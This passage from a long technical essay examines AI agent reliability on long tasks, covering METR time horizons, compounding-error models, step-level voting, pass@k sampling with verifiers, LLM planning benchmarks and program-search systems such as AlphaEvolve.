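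Under this model, a 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and a 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR had found that the 50% horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. At that pace, Ord calculated, agents would reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after they reached 50%.

The 80% horizon is easier to check because METR publishes it. Solving 2^(−t/T) = 0.8 gives t = 0.322T. The table applies this to three models on METR's original suite. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord, those for GPT-5 from a forum thread, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), which copied them from METR's report on that model, and those for Claude Opus 4.5 directly from METR.

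| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

A constant failure rate implies that a model's 80% horizon is about three times shorter than its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this prediction was close enough that Ord attributed the difference to noise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the predicted 80% horizon is more than three times too long. That model's 50% horizon was double GPT-5's, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. In METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), 80% horizons were already four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

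### What the mismatch may mean

One explanation is that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. For example, an agent might misunderstand the task at the start and fail, or understand it and then rarely go wrong. The Weibull curve, exp(−(t/λ)^κ), a standard tool in the statistics of how long things last, allows for this by adding a shape parameter κ to Ord's model. The risk is constant if κ = 1, falls over the task if κ is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. A reanalysis of METR's data found κ below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He remained puzzled by the gap between Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons. An unusually low κ would have explained it, but the model's fitted κ was similar to that of other models.

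Another explanation is that the failure rate is constant during each task but differs between tasks. Suppose half the tasks suit an agent, which has a half-life of 20 hours on them, and the other half don't, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Across the whole set, its 50% horizon would be about 118 minutes and its 80% horizon about 21 minutes. The ratio is 0.18, the same as GPT-5's, although the risk of failure never falls during any task. The tasks that don't suit the agent lower its overall success rate at short lengths, while those that do keep the rate higher at long ones. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

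Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curve doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for Claude Opus 4.5, a set of tasks can reproduce the fitted curve exactly whether the failure rate within each task is constant, falling or rising.

Comparing two attempts at a short task with one attempt at a longer task helps show whether the risk of failure changes over time. If the risk is constant, the chance that two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed should equal the chance that one attempt at a similar two-hour task succeeds. If the chance is higher for the two short attempts, the second hour of the long task must be riskier than the first. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's records of individual runs and found no model for which the evidence clearly favoured a falling risk.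 For all five of the most capable models on the original suite, the estimates suggested a rising risk.

This result rests on assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that difficulty is distributed the same way among short and long tasks. On METR's newer suite, it also depends on the source of the human times. None of ten leading models showed a clear rise when the analysis included only tasks that METR had timed people doing. A rise also wouldn't necessarily mean that agents get worse as they work, because tasks that take people twice as long may be more than twice as hard for agents. Zhao suggests testing this by running the same task at several lengths.

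Retries and votes work on slips, the mistakes a model makes on one attempt and not on another. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that an agent's repeated runs on a METR task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. Where every run fails, more attempts are unlikely to help, because the agent is missing something the task needs.

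### Errors that breed errors

METR's data can't replace a controlled experiment like the one Sinha and colleagues ran. They tested how long a model can keep going when it is given the plan and all the knowledge it needs. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, and added it to a running total. Every model except the two smallest, which had 4 billion parameters, was almost perfect on the first turn.

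Even so, by turn 15 the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having got every turn right. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, although the task needed no extra knowledge. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, whereas the simple formula assumes a constant p.

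The fall in accuracy might have come from the longer context alone, or from the models reacting to their own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and greater model size did not eliminate it. They suggest that it comes from training a model to continue text in the most likely way, since the most likely continuation of a page of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

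Two other changes did help, one to the scaffold and one to the weights. The scaffold deleted all but the most recent turns, so the model saw fewer of its old mistakes. This suits a running total, where only the latest figure matters, but would be risky in a task where the model needs a detail from an hour earlier. The change to the weights was reinforcement learning. Versions of Qwen3 trained this way to reason before answering did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking models to recheck their work helped less. The Gemma3 models improved early on, but the checking used up their context windows, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

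Reasoning also let models complete longer tasks in a single turn. Without it, even the largest models could not add more than about six numbers in one turn with 80% accuracy. Claude 4 Sonnet with reasoning could add 432 at the same accuracy, and GPT-5 could add 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, that would require about 99.99% accuracy on each addition. These models date from 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the limits of later ones.

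The task is artificial, and any scaffold that let the model write a short program would remove the difficulty. But Sinha and colleagues also read published records of failed runs on more realistic agent benchmarks. They judged by hand, without a controlled comparison, that the failures resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on one benchmark, 33% on another and 48% on a third.

The shape of the decline also varies with the task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) used 10,664 runs to compare several curves for 36 combinations of model and task. Geometric decay, the pⁿ pattern, fitted best in 28. In the other eight, success dropped more abruptly, and some strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain task length, then collapsed. An evaluator who tested such a model only below that length would have no warning of the collapse.

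### Voting on every step

The reply to the compounding argument comes from engineering. Computer memory and communication lines also corrupt individual bits, so engineers have long added redundancy to correct the errors as they arise. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They cut a task into the smallest possible steps, put each step to the model several times in separate calls, and accepted an answer once it led every other by k votes.

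The formula for this rule is short enough to derive. Suppose each vote is independent, is right with probability p, and otherwise falls on one particular wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains w wrong votes, it must contain w + k right ones, so its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The wrong answer wins this mirrored sequence, which has probability pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. Dividing the first by the second gives (p/(1 − p))ᵏ, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has one such mirror image, so the right answer is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely to win overall. One of the two answers must win in the end, which makes the probability that the right one does

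1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If each vote is independently correct with probability p = 0.99, requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote divides the odds of a wrong decision by 99. Over a million steps, increasing the required lead from three votes to four raises the chance of finishing without an error from about 36% to about 99%.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong decision per step | Chance of a million correct steps |
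|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 1 in 100 | Effectively zero |
| 2 | 1 in about 9,800 | Effectively zero |
| 3 | 1 in about 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in about 96 million | 99% |

Requiring a lead of four votes takes just over four votes per step on average, because most steps produce no disagreement. With the same weights, about four times as many calls therefore make success nearly certain on a task that would otherwise almost certainly fail. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of calls grows only slightly faster than the number of steps.

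Voting only works if each call handles a small step. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, at 99% accuracy per move, the chance of getting them all right would be about 1 in 23,000, so there would almost never be two correct batches to agree with each other. Voting on such batches would cost more than 10,000 times as much as voting on single moves, according to the cost formula in Meyerson and colleagues' paper.

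### A million moves without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested their system, MAKER, on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier research, leading models working alone solved the puzzle reliably up to five or six disks and then failed completely.

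The team used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning. Each call gave the model the current position and the previous move, and the model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which the scaffold passed to the next call. The model made errors in around one in a thousand ordinary short replies. At exactly that rate, requiring a lead of two votes would give about a 35% chance of finishing, and requiring a lead of three would give more than 99%. The team required a lead of three (k = 3), and the system made every move correctly.

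The scaffold also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Long replies were far less accurate, apparently because the model kept writing once its reasoning had gone wrong. Discarding them barely changed the average error rate because they were rare. It helped mainly by reducing the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, which are the cases in which voting can fail.

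Every prompt contained a complete strategy for solving the puzzle with an even number of disks. Meyerson and colleagues also decided what counted as a step, how many steps there would be, and what information each call would pass to the next. The model only had to apply the rule to the current position, much as in Schuurmans's Turing machine. The researchers say they were testing execution, not insight. They also report that models usually suggest the same strategy when they aren't given one, so the weights did contain the method. But gpt-4.1-mini lacked the reliability to follow it for a million steps, and the scaffold supplied that reliability.

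This is about as clear a gain in dependable capability as a scaffold could provide, but a few lines of ordinary code solve the same problem perfectly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they chose the puzzle to study how errors accumulate. That is a fair reason, but it leaves open how many valuable tasks are both long enough to need this method and regular enough to allow it.

### When the method carries over

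Voting helps only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. If p falls below one half and the errors are mostly the same, voting makes the mistake more likely to win. Suppose that on one of the million steps, the model picks the same wrong move 60% of the time and the right move 40%. With k = 3, the right move wins that step only 23% of the time, so the whole task fails at least 77% of the time. A larger k makes this worse. In the Hanoi run, one step needed 18 rounds of votes for no obvious reason, though the right move won in the end. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, or using different models, to make errors less alike.

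This may explain why Sinha and colleagues found only a marginal improvement when they took a majority vote on every turn of the running total, using a model that did not reason first. Their votes probably shared the same conversation, including any earlier mistakes, so they would tend to be wrong together. MAKER gave each call a fresh prompt with only the current position, which removed the source of self-conditioning before voting.

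Someone must also know how to divide up the task. A programmer asked to find out why a website is slow can't list the steps beforehand, because each finding determines where to look next. Meyerson and colleagues have tried letting models divide tasks, with votes on the proposed divisions, and report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, though multiplication has a known method too.

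Finally, the scaffold needs a way to recognise a good step. MAKER used agreement, which works because the strategy allows only one right move from each position. Two correct pieces of code rarely match character for character, so a scaffold for programming would need a model to judge whether they are equivalent, or an outside test to check whether they work. Schemes that sample whole answers and pick one have the same problem.

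Ordinary agents only partly meet these conditions, but they can often notice that something went wrong and try again. This looser form of error correction requires the scaffold to deliver the error message and the model to use it. When METR staff read failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they found newer models much better at adapting to mistakes than GPT-4, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed. The repair rate r in the formula above therefore depends partly on the weights.

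### Time horizons in late 2026

In January, METR (2026) replaced its original suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1, and revised its estimates for many models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists rounded 50% horizons as of April.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
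| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain. METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving too few to show where it would start to fail. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. It warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was describing capabilities that were rising fast and getting harder to measure.

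Horizon estimates are even less certain at high reliability. Ord notes that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. Much useful work needs at least 99% reliability, so an employer can't tell from a 50% horizon of 12 hours what an agent can do unsupervised.

A time horizon measures a model and a scaffold together, so the rise in the table doesn't show how much came from each. METR has compared scaffolds separately. The rise does show that compounding errors have not limited agents to short tasks, although LeCun's formula would suggest such a limit if its error rate stayed fixed.

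However, METR's tasks may make agents look more capable than they are, because the tasks are self-contained and a program can score them automatically. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data released by OpenAI and Google, that agents manage much shorter tasks in the companies' own work, and that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than expected from extrapolating METR's trend. Differences in how the companies and METR define a task could explain part of the gap. Still, the lower performance is consistent with METR's transcripts, in which staff saw agents struggle most without clear feedback. When nothing reveals a mistake, the scaffold has no error message to pass on, so the agent again has to get every step right the first time.

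## What search, outside checkers and planners contribute

Besides passing on error messages, a scaffold can collect many of a model's attempts at a problem and pick out a correct one, or give the problem to another program to solve. Part of the problem-solving then happens outside the weights, which makes it harder to decide how much of the result is due to the model.

### Many attempts at one problem

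Researchers measure the value of repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If each attempt is correct with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 0.001 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds (its pass@1,000) is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A thousand attempts produce one correct answer on average, but some batches contain several and about 37% contain none. Raising the chance of at least one success to 95% takes about 3,000 attempts.

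Because p isn't known in advance, researchers estimate pass@k by generating N attempts, counting the c correct ones, and calculating the share of all possible sets of k attempts that include at least one correct attempt. The formula is 1 − (N−c choose k)/(N choose k). If one of ten attempts is correct, half of the possible sets of five include it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 0.1 into the simpler formula would give 41%, and estimates made that way are too low on average.

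*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) used this measure on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% in one attempt and 56% at least once in 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Each attempt was a full run in the same coding scaffold. Five attempts with DeepSeek also solved more issues than one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29.6% against 26.7%), for about a fifth of the price. These scores are now out of date, but the way they rise with the number of attempts is still informative.

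After 250 attempts, 44% of the issues remained unsolved. If every issue had the same 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, ten attempts would have solved about 82% of them, and 250 would have solved practically all. The 15.9% average combined issues that the model solved easily with issues on which it almost never succeeded, much like the METR tasks on which an agent's runs tended to all succeed or all fail. If the model had a chance above about 1.2% per attempt on an issue, it would fail all 250 attempts less than 5% of the time.

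### Choosing the right attempt

A correct answer among a thousand is useless to someone who can't identify it. In the SWE-bench Lite experiment, the tests used to score the benchmark also identified the successful attempts, but a developer with a new bug may not have such tests.

Brown and colleagues measured how much this matters on MATH, a set of math word problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts each, and to 98.44% with 10,000. They then chose final answers without knowing the solutions, using either majority vote or a reward model, a network trained to rate answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the largest improvement in the share of correct final answers was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Voting on whole answers fails here, as it can on single steps, when a wrong answer appears more often than the correct one.

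The scaffold needs a verifier, a program or procedure outside the model that checks whether a proposed answer is correct. A verifier is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer. Soundness matters more as correct answers become rarer. Suppose a set of tests passes every correct program but also passes one faulty program in a hundred. If half of a model's programs are correct, about 99% of those that pass are correct. If only one in a thousand is correct, 100,000 attempts yield 100 correct programs that pass and 999 faulty ones, so only about 9% of those that pass are correct.

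Good verifiers exist for only some kinds of work. A proof checker can confirm a formal proof, but nothing comparable exists for an essay or a business strategy. Some harmful tasks also have verifiers. An attacker looking for a security flaw can test each candidate on a copy of the target and see whether it gives access.

### Whether the weights contained the answer

Brown and colleagues point out that any model that gives every sequence of tokens some chance would solve every problem if it had unlimited attempts. A program that typed at random would too, so success after unlimited attempts shows only that the answer is computable in principle.

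Comparing the model with random typing gives a better idea of what the weights contribute. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible strings of 200 tokens. Even if 10¹⁰⁰ of them were working programs for some task, random typing would find one only once in 10⁸⁴⁰ attempts. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has already done almost all of the work of narrowing the search. The verifier adds only about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000) by picking one candidate out of about a thousand.

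Success over many attempts is weaker evidence of ability when answers are short. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems in one attempt and 57% within 10,000 attempts. Many of the answers are small numbers, so lucky guesses probably account for much of the increase.

How much repeated sampling helps also depends on the model's weights. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, 10,000 attempts raised the share that Gemma-2B solved from 0.02% to 7.1%. None of the eight Pythia models solved any problems in 10,000 attempts, although the largest had 12 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models had seen less code in training. Repeated sampling helps when a model has a small chance of solving a problem, but not when that chance is practically zero.

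Developers can elicit an answer that appears once in a thousand attempts only if they can run enough attempts and have a reliable way to check the results, as with the bug repair that succeeds once in twenty. Adding such a check therefore changes what the system can do without changing the model.

### The claim that language models cannot plan

The best-known argument for outside checkers comes from research on planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. In Blocksworld, a standard test, the planner rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Researchers write such problems in PDDL, a formal language for specifying the conditions and effects of every action. A program called VAL can then check each step of a proposed plan and whether the plan reaches the goal.

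*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models can neither plan by themselves nor check their own plans. PlanBench, the group's benchmark, has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34% of them, but only 4% in Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same problems with misleading names for the actions and objects. An ordinary planning program does equally well on both versions because it ignores what the names mean. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded that the models were probably retrieving something close to plans they had seen in training.

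Kambhampati and colleagues also argued that a system that takes constant time to produce each token can't be doing principled reasoning, since hard problems need more work than easy ones. This applies to a model that answers at once, but Merrill and Sabharwal's results show that it doesn't apply to one that writes out intermediate steps. Kambhampati and colleagues objected that chain of thought changes the original prompt or training, and reported that it did little to improve planning in the models of the time.

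They have a similar objection to ReAct, the loop of thoughts and actions. They cite *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* for the finding that such step-by-step prompting was largely ineffective at improving plans. They say ReAct succeeded in the household text game by avoiding the hard part of planning, where steps toward one goal interfere with another. The prompts either dealt with one subgoal at a time or relied on the game letting the agent recover from bad moves. If so, the gains came partly from the game and partly from the worked examples in the prompt.

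The claim about self-checking has more direct evidence. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four types. In the Game of 24, the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. The table shows the percentage solved.

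| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| GPT-4 criticises and revises its own answers | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Sound verifier reports only that the answer is wrong | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Sound verifier reports the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Sound verifier, same prompt up to 15 times | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
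| Sound verifier, same prompt up to 25 times | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |

Self-criticism made GPT-4 worse at every type of problem tested except Blocksworld. In a separate test of its judgement on graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so in the loop it would usually discard a good answer and carry on to a bad one. A sound verifier improved the results on all four types of problem, even when the scaffold only repeated the original prompt.

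### Models that propose and programs that check

As a remedy, Kambhampati and colleagues propose a scaffold design called LLM-Modulo. The model proposes a plan, and several programs called critics each check it against one kind of requirement. If the plan passes every check, the scaffold returns it. Otherwise, a controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt for the model to revise the plan. If no plan passes within a fixed number of rounds, the scaffold stops without returning one. If the critics are sound and cover every requirement, any plan the system returns is correct, but how often it returns one depends on the model.

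Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, tested the design on travel planning and scheduling. In one example, GPT-4o-mini planned a three-day trip but chose a room with a longer minimum stay. A critic caught this, and the next prompt named the room and the rule it broke. With up to ten rounds, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 8.3% to 23.9% on the Travel Planner test, from 3.4% to 40% on planning trips between cities, and from 56.1% to 83.3% on finding meeting times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started higher on trips between cities and improved less, from 39.4% to 47%.

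GPT-4o-mini solved 2.8% of the Travel Planner problems when asked directly, 2.2% with chain of thought, none with ReAct, and 15% with the critics. This version of the test put all the necessary information in the prompt, so ReAct's ability to look things up did not help.

These gains are less impressive than they look, because the critics were the same code that the benchmark uses for grading. In effect, the system could submit up to ten answers and receive a grade after each one. Outside a benchmark, users have to supply their own critics. But Gundawar and colleagues also asked GPT-4-Turbo to write critics, and these matched the originals after small corrections. A model that checks answers badly by reading them may still write a program that checks them well. Such a critic runs outside the model, but much of the knowledge in it comes from the weights.

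A sound verifier is useful even when the system succeeds on only 24% of requests. On the other 76%, the system reports that it found no plan, whereas the model alone would have returned a plausible but flawed one.

Verifiers helped much less on problems where the model rarely proposed anything useful. Kambhampati and colleagues report that VAL's feedback raised success to 82% in Blocksworld within 15 rounds, but only to about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld.

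### Reasoning models on planning problems

The claim that models can't plan began to weaken in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems in PlanBench and 52.8% of the Mystery versions, which use misleading names. It still solved 37.3% when those names were replaced with random strings. It did much worse on larger problems, solving only 24% of those that needed at least 20 steps. It also recognised only 27 of 100 impossible Blocksworld problems as impossible, and gave full plans for another 54.

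In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested later models on much harder problems. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked the result. The comparison programs included the winners of the 2023 International Planning Competition, which had 30 minutes per task.

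| Planner or model | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (competition winner) | 234 | 234 |
| LAMA (common baseline planner) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

GPT-5 also found a valid plan of 1,729 steps. A model with an independent 1% chance of a fatal error at each step would produce a valid plan that long about once in 35 million attempts.

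Memory might explain part of Gemini's success with random names. In its written reasoning, it often recognised the underlying puzzle from the structure alone in four of the eight domains. It never recognised the other four, yet it solved only seven fewer tasks in total there with random names, so recall can't be the whole explanation. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) likewise treats the early verdict on planning as out of date.

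*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses PlanBench to compare models working alone with the same models in a scaffold that includes a planning program. On Mystery Blocksworld, the scaffold raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 33.3% to 100%, but Gemini-3-flash's only from 97.0% to 97.3%.

GPT-5.4 scored surprisingly low on its own, given GPT-5's results on much larger problems. The smaller GPT-5-mini also did far better on its own, averaging 77% across the four PlanBench tests against GPT-5.4's 28%. GPT-5.4 may have run with little or no reasoning, in which case the planner made up for reasoning ability that the experiment didn't use. The scores are also somewhat noisy because GPT-5-mini graded the plans. When La Malfa and colleagues had it grade the same GPT-5.4-only results three times, success rates on individual tests varied by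 6.8 percentage points on average.

The claim that language models cannot plan therefore no longer holds, though some of the argument behind it does. A model still cannot guarantee that its plan is valid, so a user who needs that guarantee needs a verifier. Most models still do better when a task uses familiar names. Ordinary planners typically solve these tasks within seconds on one processor core, while the models need large clusters of specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues tested only whether a plan works, and they say that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the plan has to be the shortest possible. The claim about self-checking is harder to assess because the newer experiments measured how well models produce plans, not how well they check them. Stechly and colleagues' results on self-criticism come from GPT-4, so they are weak evidence about models that reason before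 they answer.

### Solvers, filters and feedback

Outside programs are used in these systems in different ways and deserve different amounts of credit. A useful test is to ask what would happen if someone replaced the model and kept the rest of the system.

In La Malfa and colleagues' system, the model translates an English description into PDDL, and a planner finds the plan. The planner would find the same plan if a person wrote the same PDDL file, so the weights contribute only the translation. This helps people who can't write PDDL, but it adds no planning ability beyond the planner's. Translation can also introduce mistakes. On hard problems in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, Gemini-2.5-flash solved 78% alone and only 20% with the planner.

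A verifier that only filters accepts or rejects what the model proposes, so every solution the system returns came from the model. To check a graph colouring, for example, a program compares the colours at the two ends of each connection, which requires no knowledge of how to find a good colouring. The filter makes the result dependable, since the user no longer has to guess which of the model's attempts to trust.

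Feedback is harder to classify because it can change the model's next attempt. What it adds depends partly on whether the model already had the information. When the scaffold ran the tests on auth.ts, it reported facts about a file that the model had not seen. In graph colouring, the prompt describes the whole network, so a message that points 1 and 3 are both red contains only what the model could have worked out itself.

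Stechly and colleagues' results help to separate the effect of feedback from that of filtering, because both conditions used the same verifier and allowed up to 15 attempts. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, naming the first error did no better than repeating the original prompt. Its ten-point advantage in the Game of 24 could be chance, since there were only 100 problems. In Blocksworld, feedback raised the score from 68% to 87%, too large a gain to attribute to chance. Gundawar and colleagues also found that feedback affected meeting scheduling. GPT-4o-mini did consistently worse when told only that its proposed time didn't work than when given the full list of conflicts.

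The pass@k formula gives a rough test of whether a verifier's feedback improved o1-preview's later attempts or the verifier only filtered them. Valmeekam and colleagues put the model in a loop with a sound verifier and feedback, which raised its score on the longer Blocksworld problems from 24% to 98.2% in seven rounds. If the verifier had only filtered independent attempts, seven attempts would have solved at most 1 − 0.764⁷, or about 85%, of the problems. That maximum assumes that all the problems were equally hard, and any variation in difficulty would lower it. The feedback therefore probably improved the later attempts. On Sokoban, the score rose from 12.7% to 43.6%, also in seven rounds. Filtering alone could have achieved up to 61%, so this result doesn't show that the feedback helped.

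A model has to be good enough to use the feedback, so this part of a scaffold's value depends on the weights. GPT-4 gained little from corrections on most of these problems, while o1-preview seems to have gained a lot from corrections on at least one.

### Searching over programs

Some systems sample repeatedly, score the results, and build each round on earlier ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known example. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs, each encoding a possible solution. A language model receives some of the better programs and writes altered versions. An evaluator, which the user typically supplies, scores them, and the cycle repeats.

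Unlike a verifier that only accepts or rejects, a score can reward partial progress. Suppose a solution needs three separate improvements, and the model finds each one once in a hundred attempts. If it started from scratch every time, it would find all three together about once in a million attempts. If each improvement raises the score and the scaffold keeps it, the search takes about 300 attempts on average. The weights are the same in both cases, but with the scaffold the model only has to find one improvement at a time. This gain is larger than filtering alone could provide, but it requires a problem that can be solved in small steps, each with a visible effect on the score.

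*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of this kind and reports experiments that help separate the search's contribution from the model's. One problem is to fit a given number of circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. With the model fixed as Qwen3-Coder-30B, only the full search method beat AlphaEvolve's result for 32 circles. For 26 circles, a naive baseline could match the full method but needed more than twice as many evaluations. Versions that showed the model other programs as inspiration beat AlphaEvolve, but versions that only refined programs in depth did not.

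The reverse comparison keeps the search method and changes the model.

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | CodeEvolve with Qwen3-Coder-30B | CodeEvolve with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.63597 |
| 32 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.93794 | 2.93956 | 2.93950 |
| 21 circles in a rectangle (higher is better) | 2.36583 | 2.36339 | 2.36583 |
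| 11 hexagons (lower is better) | 3.93009 | 4.02786 | 3.93794 |
| 12 hexagons (lower is better) | 3.94191 | 4.01092 | 4.00001 |

For packing circles in a square, changing the model made almost no difference, so the search method mattered more. For packing 11 hexagons, switching from Qwen to the Gemini models closed most of the gap with AlphaEvolve. The contributions of the search and the weights therefore vary by problem, even within one small area of geometry. The differences are also tiny. The improvement on 32 circles is less than a tenth of one percent, which matters for setting a record but may not matter for other uses.

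Outside knowledge can also help. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) compared program search that relied only on the model's internal knowledge with a version that also did research before proposing changes. On a circle-packing problem, the search raised the score from 0.389 to 2.735 without research and to 2.981 with it. On a task that involved predicting the properties of molecules, the score rose from 0.791 to 0.797 without research and to 0.815 with it. Research therefore accounted for most of the improvement on the molecule task but only a small part of the improvement in circle packing.

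Giving the model more freedom within each round may help too. In *CVEvolve* (2026), the model could inspect the data, write its own evaluation code and look at visualisations before choosing a candidate. The best result had an error of 0.12 on held-out data, against 0.23 for an open-source version of AlphaEvolve with a fixed sequence of stages. The comparison was between whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of that freedom.

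People also put knowledge into these systems before the search begins. An AlphaEvolve user has to provide a problem description, a starting program and usually the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who worked with AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting what the system rewarded before it produced valid solutions. Some of the skill in the final program therefore came from the experts, who had to work out what they wanted precisely enough to score it automatically.

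## What happens to scores when only the scaffold changes

Most agents run in simpler scaffolds than AlphaEvolve's. Researchers can measure what these scaffolds add by running the same model in several of them on the same tasks. In some comparisons, a model's best and worst scores differ by less than one percentage point, and in others by more than 20. Much of this variation comes from the choice of scaffolds and models. Some teams compare similar scaffolds, while others compare a well-equipped scaffold with a bare one.

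### Comparisons that found little difference

METR measures most of its time horizons in two general-purpose scaffolds, and some people suspect that Claude Code and Codex would do much better, given how much work has gone into them. In February 2026, METR tested this by running Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and a plain ReAct loop, and GPT-5 in both Codex and Triframe. In Triframe, several model calls propose actions, others rate them, and the scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one.

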